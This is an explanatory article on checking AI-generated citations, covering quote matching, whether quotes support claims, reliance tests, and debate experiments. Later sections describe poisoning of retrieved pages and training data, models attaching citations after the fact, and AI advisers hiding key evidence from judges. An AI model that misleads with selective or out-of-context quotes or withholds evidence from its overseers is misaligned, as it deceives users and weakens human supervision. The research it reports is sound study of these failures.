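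With 50-character windows, the same sentence would score only 8 per cent. Longer windows also produce fewer chance matches. In a large part of the Pile, Marone and Van Durme found that 79 per cent of 10-character strings also occurred elsewhere, compared with 7.5 per cent of 25-character strings and 1.6 per cent of 50-character strings. But 50-character windows don't work for quotes shorter than 50 characters, and two documents may still share a passage longer than 50 characters.

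OLMoTrace can show the same mistake as a highlight. It would find one match from "Marie" to "in" and another from "was" to "1954". If it keeps both, it merges them because they overlap, and highlights the whole false sentence. A user would have to open the documents to discover that neither contains the sentence. SimpleTrace avoids this problem by merging two matches only if the combined text also occurs in the corpus.

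*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) illustrates OLMoTrace with a short biography of Celine Dion that breaks into five matching pieces, such as "Charlemagne, Quebec, Canada, Dion began". Each piece appears somewhere in the training data, but the matches don't show that any one document contains the whole biography or that the pieces belong together.

Stock phrases also produce empty matches. In Barmina and colleagues' tests with ordinary prompts, most outputs that fully matched the training data were short, such as "Thank you!". Without any prompt, the models mostly reproduced duplicated material such as software licences and templates.

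A quote check has to match the whole quote, and a suffix array can do this as quickly as it finds fragments. A Bloom filter can't do it reliably, because it stores only strings of a fixed length, and finding every piece of a quote doesn't prove that the pieces occur together.

### Unnamed sources and private corpora

Because a Bloom filter doesn't store where a string came from, it can't show whether a sentence comes from Meredith Broussard's book or her radio interview. A match in a filter built only from Wikipedia at least narrows the source to Wikipedia. *StarCoder* (2023), which introduced a model for writing code, uses a 26 GB filter to quickly flag output that overlaps with the training data. Users can then look for the origin in a full search index.

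Full indexes take a lot of storage and processor time. Barmina and colleagues' index for OLMo 3 takes up 52 terabytes and took 60,000 to 70,000 hours of processor time to build. Most developers also keep their training data private, even when they release the model, so outsiders can't index it. Marone and Van Durme suggest that companies could publish a Bloom filter instead of the data, since the filter contains no readable text.

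Outsiders who have neither the training data nor a filter sometimes try membership inference, which uses a model's behaviour to estimate whether a text was in its training data. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that this method can't prove the text was there. To measure how often it gives a false alarm, researchers would have to run it on an otherwise identical model trained without the text, and retraining a large model to do this is impractical.

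A quote check doesn't need the training data. Weller and colleagues didn't know which version of Wikipedia OpenAI's models had trained on, but they could still check whether the output occurred in the copy they had. A current copy is enough to check whether a sentence is in Wikipedia, regardless of where the model learned it.

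## Whether a matching quote supports the claim

A quote supports a claim if it is enough, read alone, to establish the claim. Suppose a medical guideline contains this sentence:

> Low-dose aspirin may be considered for adults with diabetes who are at increased cardiovascular risk.

A model writes "Adults with diabetes should take 81 mg of aspirin a day" and cites a word-for-word quote, which says aspirin "may be considered" for adults with diabetes who are at increased risk. The quote passes any quote check, but the claim goes beyond it by adding a dose, including all adults with diabetes, and changing "may be considered" to "should". A nurse who trusted the claim could recommend aspirin to patients the quote doesn't cover.

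A reader who sees only the quote can't confirm the dose, so the quote doesn't support it. This is true even if the dose is correct and the guideline gives it in the sentence after the quote.

The user's question can supply part of a claim. If a nurse asks about a 60-year-old woman with diabetes and a high cardiovascular risk, a quote supporting the answer "She could consider low-dose aspirin" doesn't have to mention her age. Anyone judging whether a quote supports a claim therefore has to see the question too.

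### Why string matching can't test support

A quote check compares the quote with the source, not with the claim. A developer could extend it to count the words that the claim and the quote share, but the count would not reliably show whether the quote supports the claim. If the quote is "The drug did not reduce mortality in adults over 65", it shares nearly all its words with the claim "The drug reduced mortality in adults over 65", which it contradicts, and almost none with "Older patients on the treatment were no less likely to die", which means much the same thing.

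A narrower rule could require every number in the claim to appear in the quote. It would flag the 81 mg, but not the missing condition or the word "should". It would also wrongly flag "half" when the quote has "50 per cent". Researchers use human raters, entailment models or judge models to assess more generally whether a quote supports a claim.

Human raters set the standard for the other two methods, although raters don't always agree. In Zhang and colleagues' study of clinical answers, two raters gave the same verdict on 64 of 70 pairs of a claim and its quotes.

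An entailment model is a fairly small network that estimates how likely it is that one text follows from another. Many benchmarks use one to score citations because it takes little compute to run. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) found evidence that such models can miss plain contradictions. They changed a fact, typically a date, throughout the passages they gave a language model, then asked the same question again. Some answers followed the edited passages, while others kept the original value but cited a passage that now contained a different one. With Qwen2.5-7B, the passages supported none of the 35 answers that kept the original value, yet an entailment model gave these answers a higher average score than those that followed the passages (0.329 against 0.214). Three other entailment models also did no better than chance.

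Abbas and colleagues argue that this happens because a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer. That doesn't fit their own test, in which the edited passages disagreed with the answer. It seems more likely that the entailment models gave little weight to one changed value in a passage that was otherwise on topic. If so, they are a poor choice for checking doses, dates and thresholds.

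A judge model is a general language model instructed to rate whether a quote supports a claim. Zhang and colleagues used DeepSeek V4 Flash as the judge and compared its verdicts with those of the two raters, who had not seen the model's verdicts.

| Judge's verdict | Pairs | First rater agreed | Second rater agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully supported | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Partially supported | 30 | 26 | 25 |
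| Not supported or contradicted | 10 | 8 | 7 |

Overall, the judge agreed with one rater on 91 per cent of the pairs and with the other on 89 per cent, about as often as the raters agreed with each other. The judge was stricter than the rater in every disagreement, so its support rates are more likely to be too low than too high. However, the sample is small, and both raters helped write the study.

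### How the clinical-guideline study worked

Zhang and colleagues tested 14 models from six companies on questions about four American guidelines on heart disease prevention, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. GPT-4o mini wrote the 222 questions, three for each of 74 subsections. One asks for a fact, one describes a patient, and one asks how to discuss the options with a patient. Two clinical professionals had reviewed an earlier set of 135 questions. One approved them all, and the other suggested new wording for five.

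DeepSeek V4 Flash used short summaries to choose the relevant guideline sections for each question. In trials, it found the subsection the question was based on about 92 per cent of the time. The researchers ran this step once and gave every model the same sections, so differences in retrieval can't explain differences between the models.

The prompt asked for two or three short sentences, with a citation after each clinical claim that named a section and contained a short verbatim quote. The answers then went through four stages:

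1. *Claim.* A program removed the citations and split the answer into sentences. DeepSeek V4 Flash kept the sentences that made a checkable clinical claim.
2. *Citation.* Each claim needed a citation, and a citation counted only for the nearest claim before it.
3. *Match.* At least one of the claim's quotes had to occur in the cited section as an exact, normalised or elided match. Normalisation also removed the guidelines' reference numbers, bullets and table markup.
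4. *Support.* The judge read the question, the claim and the matching quotes, and decided whether the quotes supported all of the claim, part of it or none of it, or contradicted it. It took three votes on each claim and went with the majority.

The table gives results for nine of the models. The first column of figures is the verbatim rate, which is a share of quotes. The other columns are shares of claims.

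| Model | Quotes that match | Claims with a matching quote | Claims with a matching quote and full support |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 99.1% | 78.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.4% | 98.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 100.0% | 73.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.2% | 97.6% | 72.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100.0% | 98.0% | 37.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 97.6% | 90.2% | 36.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 99.1% | 97.9% | 33.1% |
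| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 69.0% | 56.5% | 24.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 66.2% | 36.3% | 13.2% |

All 1,065 of Claude Opus 5's quotes passed the quote check, but they fully supported only slightly more than a third of its claims. GPT-5.4 miscopied more often, yet its quotes fully supported twice as large a share of its claims. Among models that copy well, the verbatim rate therefore gives almost no indication of how well the quotes support the claims.

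The weakest models failed earlier. Only 44.8 per cent of Claude Haiku 4.5's quotes matched exactly, and normalisation accounted for most of the other matches in its total of 69.0 per cent. The model also added summaries without citations, and it often made the evidence part of the sentence itself, so only a fragment remained after the program removed the citation. Only 345 of its 792 sentences counted as claims.

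GPT-4.1 mini tended to put all its citations at the end of the answer, where they counted only for the last claim under the rule. If each citation could cover up to five claims, the share of its claims with a citation would rise from 49.6 to 86.3 per cent. Its low score is therefore partly due to where it put the citations, although a reader would also have trouble matching five quotes at the end of a paragraph to the right sentences.

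### What the quotes left out

Of Claude Opus 5's 658 claims, 645 had a matching quote. The judge found full support for 244 of these, partial support for 399 and none for 2. It found no contradictions. Across all 14 models, it found only two contradictions in 7,049 claims with matching quotes.

Zhang and colleagues sorted the shortfalls into four types. The totals below add up their figures for all the models.

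| Type | What the claim does | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported addition | Adds a point that isn't in the quote | 2,725 | 86.6% |
| Strength inflation | Turns "may" into "should", or drops a hedge | 293 | 9.3% |
| Scope inflation | Extends a statement about one group to a larger group | 115 | 3.7% |
| Causal upgrade | Presents an association as a cause | 12 | 0.4% |

In one addition, Opus 5 wrote that a pregnant patient should hear about taking low-dose aspirin "from 12 weeks' gestation". The quote recommended "low-dose (81 mg/day) aspirin to reduce the risk of preeclampsia" but didn't mention when to start. In another, GLM-5.2 gave the doses of two statins, drugs that lower cholesterol, but its quote only named the drugs and said they were preferred for high-risk patients.

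A sentence doesn't count as fully supported if the quote lacks even one of its details. Longer sentences usually contain more details, and Opus 5 wrote many more long sentences than GPT-5.4 did. But GPT-5.4 also did better on claims of similar length.

| Length of claim | GPT-5.4, fully supported | Claude Opus 5, fully supported |
|---|---|---|
| Under 25 words | 81.0% | 59.3% |
| 25 to 34 words | 76.4% | 42.6% |
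| 35 words or more | 72.1% | 28.1% |

Among claims that had a matching quote, the quote supported the claim for 76.9 per cent of GPT-5.4's claims and 37.8 per cent of Opus 5's. If Opus 5 had written the same mix of short and long claims as GPT-5.4 but kept its own success rate at each length, its overall rate would have been 44.5 per cent. Claim length therefore explains about 7 points of the 39-point gap.

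The amount of quoted text relative to the length of the claim probably explains some of the rest. GPT-5 mini quoted about 230 characters to support a typical claim of 165, while Opus 5 quoted about 285 for a typical claim of 242.

### Finding the missing evidence

A claim may be only partially supported because the answering model added something that none of the guideline sections contained, or because it didn't quote evidence that was there. To find out which, Zhang and colleagues gave DeepSeek V4 Flash the question, the claim and every section the answering model had read. They told it to copy out passages that together supported the whole claim, and a program then checked that the passages were verbatim.

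For Opus 5, this search found evidence for 316 of the 345 partially supported claims that contained an addition. Adding the 244 claims that already had full support gives 560 of 658, or 85.1 per cent. The share rose from 75.6 to 92.7 per cent for GPT-5.4 and from 78.3 to 92.8 per cent for GPT-5 mini. It reached only 38.6 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5, because the search didn't cover claims that had no matching quote.

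Opus 5's main problem was therefore its choice of quotes, since most of the details they lacked were in the guidelines. The 37.1 per cent is the share of claims that a reader could confirm without opening the guideline, and it doesn't mean that nearly two thirds of the claims were made up. The remaining 98 claims aren't necessarily wrong either, because the search covered only one type of shortfall.

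A developer could run the same search before showing an answer and add the quotes it finds. But the 85.1 per cent figure is less reliable than the 37.1 per cent figure, because the model that found the passages also decided that they were sufficient. The program checked only whether the quotes matched the source text, and the human raters, who had assessed the original verdicts, did not assess the new ones.

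### How much the results depend on the judge and the prompt

Zhang and colleagues repeated the support stage with two other judges, GPT-5 mini and Grok 4.3. They measured each judge's agreement with DeepSeek V4 Flash by Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.79 for GPT-5 mini and 0.65 for Grok 4.3, which was much stricter.

| Judge | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 5 |
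|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 79.0% | 76.9% | 37.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 77.1% | 76.3% | 38.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 65.9% | 64.1% | 29.6% |

The figures are again shares of the claims with a matching quote. The gap between Opus 5 and the two OpenAI models is large under every judge, and GPT-5 mini didn't favour its own answers. The absolute rates are less reliable, since changing the judge moved them by 8 to 13 points.

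The rates also varied between runs. Opus 5's share of claims with a matching quote and full support was 37.1 per cent in the first run, which supplied the main results, and 43.4 and 43.2 per cent in two repeats. Even its highest share was far below GPT-5.4's.

The prompt caused part of the problem, because it asked for "a SHORT verbatim passage". In a further test, the researchers asked instead for a passage "that supports EVERY point the claim makes". Quotes became 27 per cent longer on average, and full support rose by an average of 11.3 points among claims with a matching quote. The share of all claims with full support rose to 54.0 per cent for Opus 5, 88.2 for GPT-5.4 and 88.6 for GPT-5 mini. For some models, the longer quotes matched slightly less often. GPT-5 mini's share of claims with a matching quote, for example, fell from 99.1 to 94.7 per cent. The extra support outweighs this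 loss, so a developer should ask for quotes that cover the whole claim, and for short quotes only where they can still do so.

Zhang and colleagues warn that their questions are synthetic and that the guidelines contain the answers, so models may do worse on real questions. DeepSeek V4 Flash, one of the 14 models tested, also chose the sections, filtered the claims and judged support. Checks with other judges showed no sign of favouritism, but those judges replaced it only in the last stage, judging support. The researchers also stress that a supported claim can still be wrong, since the guideline may be out of date.

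### Citation support outside medicine

*SelfCite* (Chuang, Cohen-Wang et al., 2025) reports results for LongBench-Cite, the benchmark on which LongCite's fine-tuned models cited numbered sentences. Citation recall, the extent to which the cited sentences support each statement, depended heavily on the kind of question. GPT-4o scored 79.0 on questions about a single document but 55.7 on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents. Claude 3 Sonnet scored 64.7 and 46.4. These models are old, but the difficulty resembles the one in the clinical study, where the models often quoted evidence for only part of a claim. The two studies' scores are not comparable, because LongBench-Cite gives credit for partial support.

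*Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) reports a similar result from an older benchmark, ALCE, in which even the best systems gave complete supporting citations for only about half of their answers.

Abbas and colleagues found much higher figures with an easier test, which checked only whether the cited passage contained the particular date or number in the claim. Four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters answered from the passages, and 86 to more than 99 per cent of the cited claims passed. A support rate therefore means little unless the reader knows whether it covers one detail or the whole sentence, and whether the model cited a short quote or a full passage.

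### Support without reliance

Reliance means that the model's answer depended on the passage it quotes. A passage can support an answer even if the model did not rely on it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that answers "Berlin" when a user asks for the capital of Germany. The model cites a document that contains this fact, but it may have produced the answer from its training and attached the document afterwards. The researchers call this post-rationalisation. The answer and citation look the same as they would if the model had used the document.

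A model can also rely on a passage that doesn't support its claim. If it misreads "The drug did not reduce mortality" and writes that the drug saved lives, its answer depends on a sentence that contradicts it. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) point out in *ContextCite* that a search for supporting passages might find nothing in such a case, while a search for the passages that caused the statement would find the misread one.

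A reader who only wants to confirm a fact may not care whether the model relied on the passage it cites. A reliable document that names Berlin as the capital is good evidence however the model found it. Abbas and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that a citation cannot confirm a claim if the model didn't get the claim from the cited passage.

Whether the model relied on the text it quotes matters more when the sources disagree. Suppose a hospital's collection contains an old guideline and a new one with a different dose, and the model memorised the old dose in training. The model may answer from memory and then quote the old guideline. The quote matches and supports the claim, but the new guideline had no influence on the answer.

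### The removal test

One way to test reliance is to delete the cited passage and measure how much less likely the model becomes to give the same answer:

drop = log P(answer | question, all passages) − log P(answer | question, all passages except the cited one)

A program feeds the model the original answer, with and without the passage, and records the probability of each token rather than having the model write a new answer. The probabilities in this table are invented.

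| Situation | With the passage | Without it | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model needs the passage | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.39 |
| The model has memorised the answer | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.05 |
| Another passage contains the same fact | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.03 |

A large drop is good evidence that the model relied on the passage, but a small drop is ambiguous because the model may have gotten the answer from memory or another passage. Even in the second row, the model may have used the passage, since the test shows only that it could have answered without it.

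Chuang and colleagues combine the drop with a second measure, which keeps only the cited passage and removes everything else:

hold = log P(answer | question, cited passage only) − log P(answer | question, all passages)

If the probability is 0.70 with the cited passage alone, the hold in the first row is log(0.70/0.80), or −0.13. A value near zero means the passage alone is enough to produce the answer. The two measures sum to 1.25, and a high sum suggests that the passage is both necessary and sufficient.

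Chuang and colleagues used this sum to choose between citations. LongCite-8B generated ten sets of sentence numbers for each statement, and the program kept the set with the highest sum. This raised citation F1, which measures support as judged by GPT-4o, from 73.8 to 77.5. Also training the model to prefer such citations raised the score to 79.1. The result shows that sentences with a strong influence on an answer also tend to support it, which is useful because a program can find influential sentences without human ratings. Citation F1 doesn't measure how often the model relied on the sentences it cited.

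ContextCite, a method by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, measures how much each sentence in the context influences the model's answer, without using the model's own citations. It removes a random selection of sentences, records the probability of the original answer, and repeats this at least 32 times. It then fits a linear formula that predicts the probability from the sentences that remain, and each sentence's weight in the formula is its influence. In one example, 32 rounds were enough for a context of 98 sentences, whereas deleting one sentence at a time would have taken 98 rounds. Random removal also handles duplicates better, because some rounds leave out both copies of a fact.

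In tests with two small models, ContextCite predicted the effect of removing sentences at least as well as simpler methods, including deleting one sentence at a time. Llama-3-8B was also better at recognising its own wrong answers when it saw only the sentences ContextCite identified as most influential, instead of the whole context. But 32 extra passes through the model are a lot of computation for a chatbot, and both methods, like constrained decoding, need access to token probabilities.

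### Planting words in the wrong passage

Wallat and colleagues tested whether Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model trained to answer with citations, relied on the passages it cited. They gave it questions from Natural Questions, with five passages for each. They then took a short phrase the model had supported with a citation, added it to a different passage that should not have affected the answer, and ran the question again. If the model cited the altered passage for that phrase, they counted this as post-rationalisation.

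The model cited the altered passage in 12 per cent of cases when the passage came from a random document, 57 per cent when it was relevant but the model had not cited it before, and 55 per cent when the model had cited it for something else. The 57 per cent was measured after the researchers had planted a phrase as bait, so it isn't the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful, although the paper's summary describes it as "up to 57% of the citations" lacking faithfulness.

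Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and added a control in which they planted nothing. They found that the test is largely uninformative for passages the model had already cited elsewhere in its answer. The model cited all of these passages, by definition, when no words were planted, and 79 to 90 per cent of them when words were planted. Without the control, a researcher could have mistaken the second figure for widespread post-rationalisation.

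Khan and Bhuyan added four words to relevant passages that the model had not cited. The model's citation moved to the altered passage in 14.0 per cent of cases on Natural Questions, 9.1 and 14.8 per cent on two other sets based on Wikipedia, and 2.9 per cent on a set based on web pages. In one case, the model first cited an article about Heath Ledger for the statement that he played the Joker. After "Heath Ledger plays the" was added to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited the summary instead, although the article was still available.

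These rates are far below 57 per cent, but the two experiments used different models and different ways of choosing the planted words and counting cases, so it isn't clear which of these explains the gap. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three versions of the model that other researchers had trained to search by rewarding correct answers. On Natural Questions, these versions had rates between 12.8 and 14.7 per cent, almost the same as before the training, so rewarding correct answers evidently doesn't teach a model to cite the passage it used.

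Both experiments show that shared wording can lead a model to cite a passage. They are weaker evidence that the model answered from memory, because it may have taken the name of the actor who played the Joker from the Ledger article and then cited the wrong passage.

### Changing a fact in the source

Abbas and colleagues tested memory more directly by editing the passages. If the passages give a false date and the model still answers with the true one, it can't have taken the date from them. This happened in 1.2 per cent of the usable cases with the smallest Qwen2.5 model, 13.3 per cent with the largest (14 billion parameters), and 15.7 per cent with Llama-3.1-8B. In the four models with at least 3 billion parameters, 89 to 100 per cent of these answers from memory included a citation, about the same share as for answers from the passages.

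The rates depend on how implausible the false date is. With Qwen2.5-7B, the rate was 4.6 per cent when the researchers moved the date by two to five years, 8.2 per cent for 18 to 40 years, and 16.3 per cent for 120 to 200 years. Answers from the largest Qwen model also often gave the false date along with the true one and a note that the source seemed wrong. The experiment therefore partly measures how readily a model rejects an implausible source. When the model's memory and the passage agree, as they usually do, there is nothing to reject, and the model may draw on both.

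Abbas and colleagues used these cases to measure how well the removal test identifies answers from memory. They scored it by AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen answer from memory as more suspicious than a randomly chosen one from the passages. Guessing scores 0.5. Deleting one passage at a time scored between 0.54 and 0.67, depending on the model. The best method compared the model's probabilities at the disputed token with the passages and with none, and averaged 0.79.

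A detector that catches 70 per cent of the claims a model makes from memory, but wrongly flags 25 per cent of its other claims, is too inaccurate for flagging individual citations. If 80 of 1,000 claims come from memory, it flags 56 claims correctly and 230 wrongly, so about four out of five warnings are false. A developer can learn more by editing facts in a set of test documents and counting how often the model's answers change. This gives a rate for the whole system but doesn't show whether the model relied on a particular quote.

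## Accurate quotes that mislead

A quote can match its source word for word, fully support the claim beside it, and still leave the reader with a false belief. The source may be wrong, or its author may not have meant the words literally. The quote may omit nearby words that reverse its meaning. Or the quotes may all be true and in context but favour the same side. A reader can't detect these problems by comparing the claim with the quote, unlike those in the clinical-guideline study, where the claims often went further than the quotes.

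### False sources and statements not meant literally

Suppose the manufacturer of a drug publishes this sentence on its website:

> The drug cut deaths in adults over 65 by 30 per cent.

Suppose a company publishes a made-up figure on a web page. A model retrieves the page, repeats the figure and quotes the sentence that states it. The quote matches the page exactly and supports the whole claim, and the model relied on it, but the answer is still false because the page is wrong.

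An answer can also be false because the model took fiction, a joke or a slogan literally. Menick and colleagues found many such cases when they tested their quoting system, GopherCite, on TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions.

The researchers tested the same answers in two ways. In one test, raters saw each answer with its quote and judged whether the answer was plausible and supported. In the other, they saw the answer without its quote, next to the benchmark's lists of correct and incorrect answers, and judged whether it was literally true and whether it was informative, meaning that it told the user something about the question.

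| Rating | Gopher, without quotes | GopherCite, best of 16 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Supported and plausible | Not applicable | 59.3% |
| Truthful | 31.0% | 22.4% |
| Informative | 82.2% | 96.9% |
| Truthful and informative | 21.2% | 22.2% |

Only 22.4 per cent of GopherCite's answers were truthful. Even if raters judged all of these supported and plausible, they judged the same of another 36.9 per cent that were not truthful. At least 62 per cent of the answers rated supported and plausible were therefore not truthful.

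GopherCite was truthful less often than plain Gopher, but this doesn't show that quoting made the model less accurate. The researchers had trained GopherCite to always answer directly, and an evasive answer can count as truthful on this benchmark. The share of answers that were both truthful and informative was nearly the same for both models.

Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page that gives the company's slogan as "it gives you wings". Asked what firemen do to houses that contain controversial books, it answered "burn them" and quoted a summary of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*, in which "Guy Montag is a fireman employed to burn outlawed books". Raters marked both answers as plausible and supported, though neither is true.

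The raters were being generous, because the first page supports only a claim about a slogan and the second only a claim about a novel. Their comments suggest that they knew the answers weren't true, so clearer instructions would probably have reduced the gap. They did reject an answer about palm reading that GopherCite had taken from a satirical page.

Menick and colleagues point out a problem that stricter raters would not solve. A system that has to quote something can't support a true answer that nobody has written down, and hardly anyone publishes a page explaining that Red Bull does not make people grow wings. GopherCite did better when somebody had debunked the misconception in writing. When asked what percentage of the brain people use, it correctly answered "all of it" and quoted an article on the subject.

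Menick and colleagues conclude that a claim can have supporting evidence and still be false, and that quoting is only one part of making a model truthful. Because TruthfulQA concentrates on misconceptions, its results don't show how often answers to ordinary questions are supported but false.

Restricting a system to trusted sources would exclude the manufacturer's page, but Menick and colleagues doubt that any list of approved sources could cover every subject. Even Wikipedia contains errors. A simpler precaution is to show the page title and publisher with each quote. A reader who sees "Fahrenheit 451" above the line about firemen has a good chance of recognising that the line comes from fiction.

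### Text that someone has planted

When a system retrieves pages from the open web, anyone who can publish or edit a page can add text that the model may read. Security researchers call the deliberate misuse of this poisoning. The planted text may be a false statement that looks like an answer to a likely question, or an instruction to the model.

Planted text passes a quote check because it is on the stored page. Stricter matching rules, pointer citations and constrained decoding don't change this.

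A planted sentence may pass a support test more easily than a genuine one. The advice in a real guideline is hedged and spread over several sentences, and models often quote only part of it. An attacker can write one short sentence that contains the whole claim. If the model then bases its answer on that sentence, a removal test will correctly show that the model relied on the source.

The model's own knowledge gives limited protection. In Abbas and colleagues' tests, models rarely kept a true date when the passages gave a false one, especially if the false date was plausible, and an attacker can choose a plausible falsehood.

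False pages in a model's training data can also influence its knowledge. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on false documents and compared them with models trained on matched true documents. When asked directly, the misled models gave the false answer 95.8 to 100 per cent of the time. In a game that depended on the same facts, their false choices rose by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. A false belief may therefore affect a model's decisions much less than its direct answers.

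The same study used misleading Facebook posts about arson arrests during the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. Models trained on the posts generated the claim that people had been arrested for arson, even when their output no longer included the inflated number. Misleading wording led to this claim even when the researchers kept the count at 24. A checker that compared only the numbers would have missed the problem.

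A second source helps if it is independent. If five websites copy the planted sentence, a program will find five exact matches, but they all come from the same person. Someone has to find out where the statement first appeared and how its author could have known it.

### Quotes without the context that reverses them

In this example, the source as a whole is accurate:

> Our first analysis showed that the drug reduced mortality in adults over 65. That analysis counted some patients twice. After we corrected the error, the effect disappeared.

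A model might claim that an analysis showed a drug to reduce mortality in adults over 65, and quote the first sentence of the source passage in full, word for word. The quote supports the claim, but anyone who reads the next two sentences of the passage learns that the analysis was wrong.

The missing context isn't always in the next sentence. These invented examples show other places where it can be.

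| What the reader sees | What the quote leaves out | How to reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| "the drug cures arthritis" | "There is no evidence that", at the start of the sentence | Show the whole sentence |
| "Give children aspirin for a fever." | The heading "Dangerous advice to ignore" | Show the section heading |
| "This drug has saved thousands of lives." | "The company's lawyer told the jury:" | Show who is speaking |
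| "Mortality fell by a third." | A retraction that the journal published a year later | Search for corrections |

Software can show a fixed number of sentences around a quote, but this would miss the heading and the retraction. A developer could also have a judge model assess the claim twice, once with the quote alone and once with the whole section. If the quote alone supports the claim but the section contradicts it, the missing context probably matters. The wider search in the clinical-guideline study didn't test this, because it was limited to finding passages that supported the claim.

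Researchers who classify deceptive behaviour treat accurate but misleading quotes as a form of deception. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) groups accurate quotes taken out of context with selective citation of real sources. *AVCORP* (2026) separates misframing, which places accurate information in a misleading context, from cherry-picking, which presents only the favourable evidence. This distinction is useful to anyone building a checker, because a checker can usually detect an out-of-context quote from the source itself but may have to search other sources to detect cherry-picking.

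Both classifications link these practices to the speaker's aims, but a model can mislead this way without any such aim. If a user asks for a quote that supports a claim, a model can follow the instruction faithfully and still leave out evidence against the claim.

### True quotes from one side

Suppose a drug has no effect, and 20 research teams each run a trial with a 5 per cent chance of wrongly finding a benefit. The chance that at least one team finds a benefit is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. A model that looks for evidence that the drug works will probably find an honest paper with a sentence it can quote. The quote will be accurate and in context, and it will support the claim that a trial found a benefit, but it could mislead a reader who isn't also told about the trials that found none.

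Menick and colleagues give a similar example, in which a model cites a study without mentioning that several later studies could not replicate it. They add that a model may present one view as settled when experts or the public disagree. They suggest having a second model look for and quote evidence against the claim. Other researchers have tested this idea in experiments on debate, a proposed way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors.

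### Judging a story from other people's quotes

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked judges to answer questions about stories they could not read. The questions came from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset, and were about science-fiction stories with a median length of about 7,000 tokens. Each question had two possible answers, the correct one and the wrong one that earlier readers had found most tempting.

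In a debate, two copies of a language model had the full text of the story and argued for opposite answers over three rounds. In consultancy, the comparison condition, a single adviser had the full text and argued for one answer while the judge or a stand-in model asked questions. The adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time, and the judge didn't know when. Each debater could write up to 150 words per round and the adviser up to 300, so judges saw at most 900 words of argument in either condition.

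GPT-4-Turbo played the debaters and the adviser in the main tests. It wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model that could not see the story picked the most persuasive one.

A quote tool checked the evidence by converting the quote and the story to lower case, removing punctuation and looking for a match. The judge saw each quote marked as verified or unverified and was told to trust only the verified ones. The tool did not check quotes that a debater had failed to mark as quotes.

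The researchers recruited 30 people as judges and selected 21 for the test, based on how well they agreed with one another and explained their decisions. These judges made 953 decisions on 47 questions. The researchers also used GPT-4-Turbo as a judge.

| Help for the judge | Human judges | GPT-4-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Two opposing debaters | 88% | 76% |
| One adviser | 78% | 54% |
| None | 60% | 48% |

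Guessing would score 50 per cent. The human score without help comes from a separate set of 24 questions, so small differences from it mean little. GPT-4-Turbo scored 92.5 per cent when it could read the story. Debate closed about 60 per cent of the gap between having no help and having the text, while a single adviser closed about 13 per cent.

### Quotes, arguments and both together

Khan and colleagues also tested how much the quotes mattered by having debaters and advisers present only quotes, only arguments, or both to a GPT-4-Turbo judge. The judge was most accurate with quotes only and least accurate with arguments only.

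Arguments alone did worst because the judge couldn't verify them. A debater with the wrong answer can invent a version of the story in which that answer is correct, and a judge who can't read the story can't tell. The researchers think their debates can't work without verified evidence.

Adding arguments to the quotes lowered the judge's accuracy, because free text gave the side with the wrong answer more ways to persuade the judge, such as giving a genuine passage a false interpretation. The researchers still used arguments and quotes together in the main experiments because this format is easier for people to read and closer to how people use language models.

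Of the 16 human judges who answered a survey during the trial phase, 81 per cent said they relied mostly on quotes. Model judges sometimes accepted unverified quotes, despite being instructed not to.

### Why verified quotes did not protect judges

Suppose a story contains these two passages, several pages apart:

> Mara swore that she would never go back to the ship.

> By morning she was on board again.

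The judge has to decide whether Mara returned to the ship. An adviser who argues that she didn't can quote the first passage, and the tool marks it as verified. If the judge asks whether any later passage shows Mara on the ship, the adviser can avoid the question by quoting a line, also genuine, about how much she feared the captain.

Judges with a single adviser had the same quote tool and text limit as judges of a debate, but they were less accurate, by 10 percentage points for humans and 22 for GPT-4-Turbo. The tool prevented invented quotes from counting as trusted evidence in both conditions, so the difference must come from what the adviser chose to show and how it argued.

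The scores of 78 and 54 per cent also don't show how badly judges did when the adviser was wrong, because each score averages accuracy with correct advisers and accuracy with wrong ones. If human judges had been right every time the adviser was right, their accuracy with wrong advisers would have been 56 per cent. The same calculation gives 8 per cent for GPT-4-Turbo. These are the lowest values the averages allow, so the true figures may be higher, but Khan and colleagues confirm that wrong advisers were the main reason for the human judges' low accuracy.

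The researchers read the transcripts of all 161 cases in which a human judge chose the wrong answer, which happened in 22 per cent of consultancies and 12 per cent of debates. In 74 per cent of the failed consultancies, or about 16 per cent of all consultancies, the judge could not get the key evidence out of an adviser who was arguing for the wrong answer. Since roughly half the advisers argued for the wrong answer, hidden evidence contributed to a wrong decision in about one in three sessions with such an adviser.

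*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that in experiments from 2023 with human advisers, too, many of the judges' errors arose because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence.

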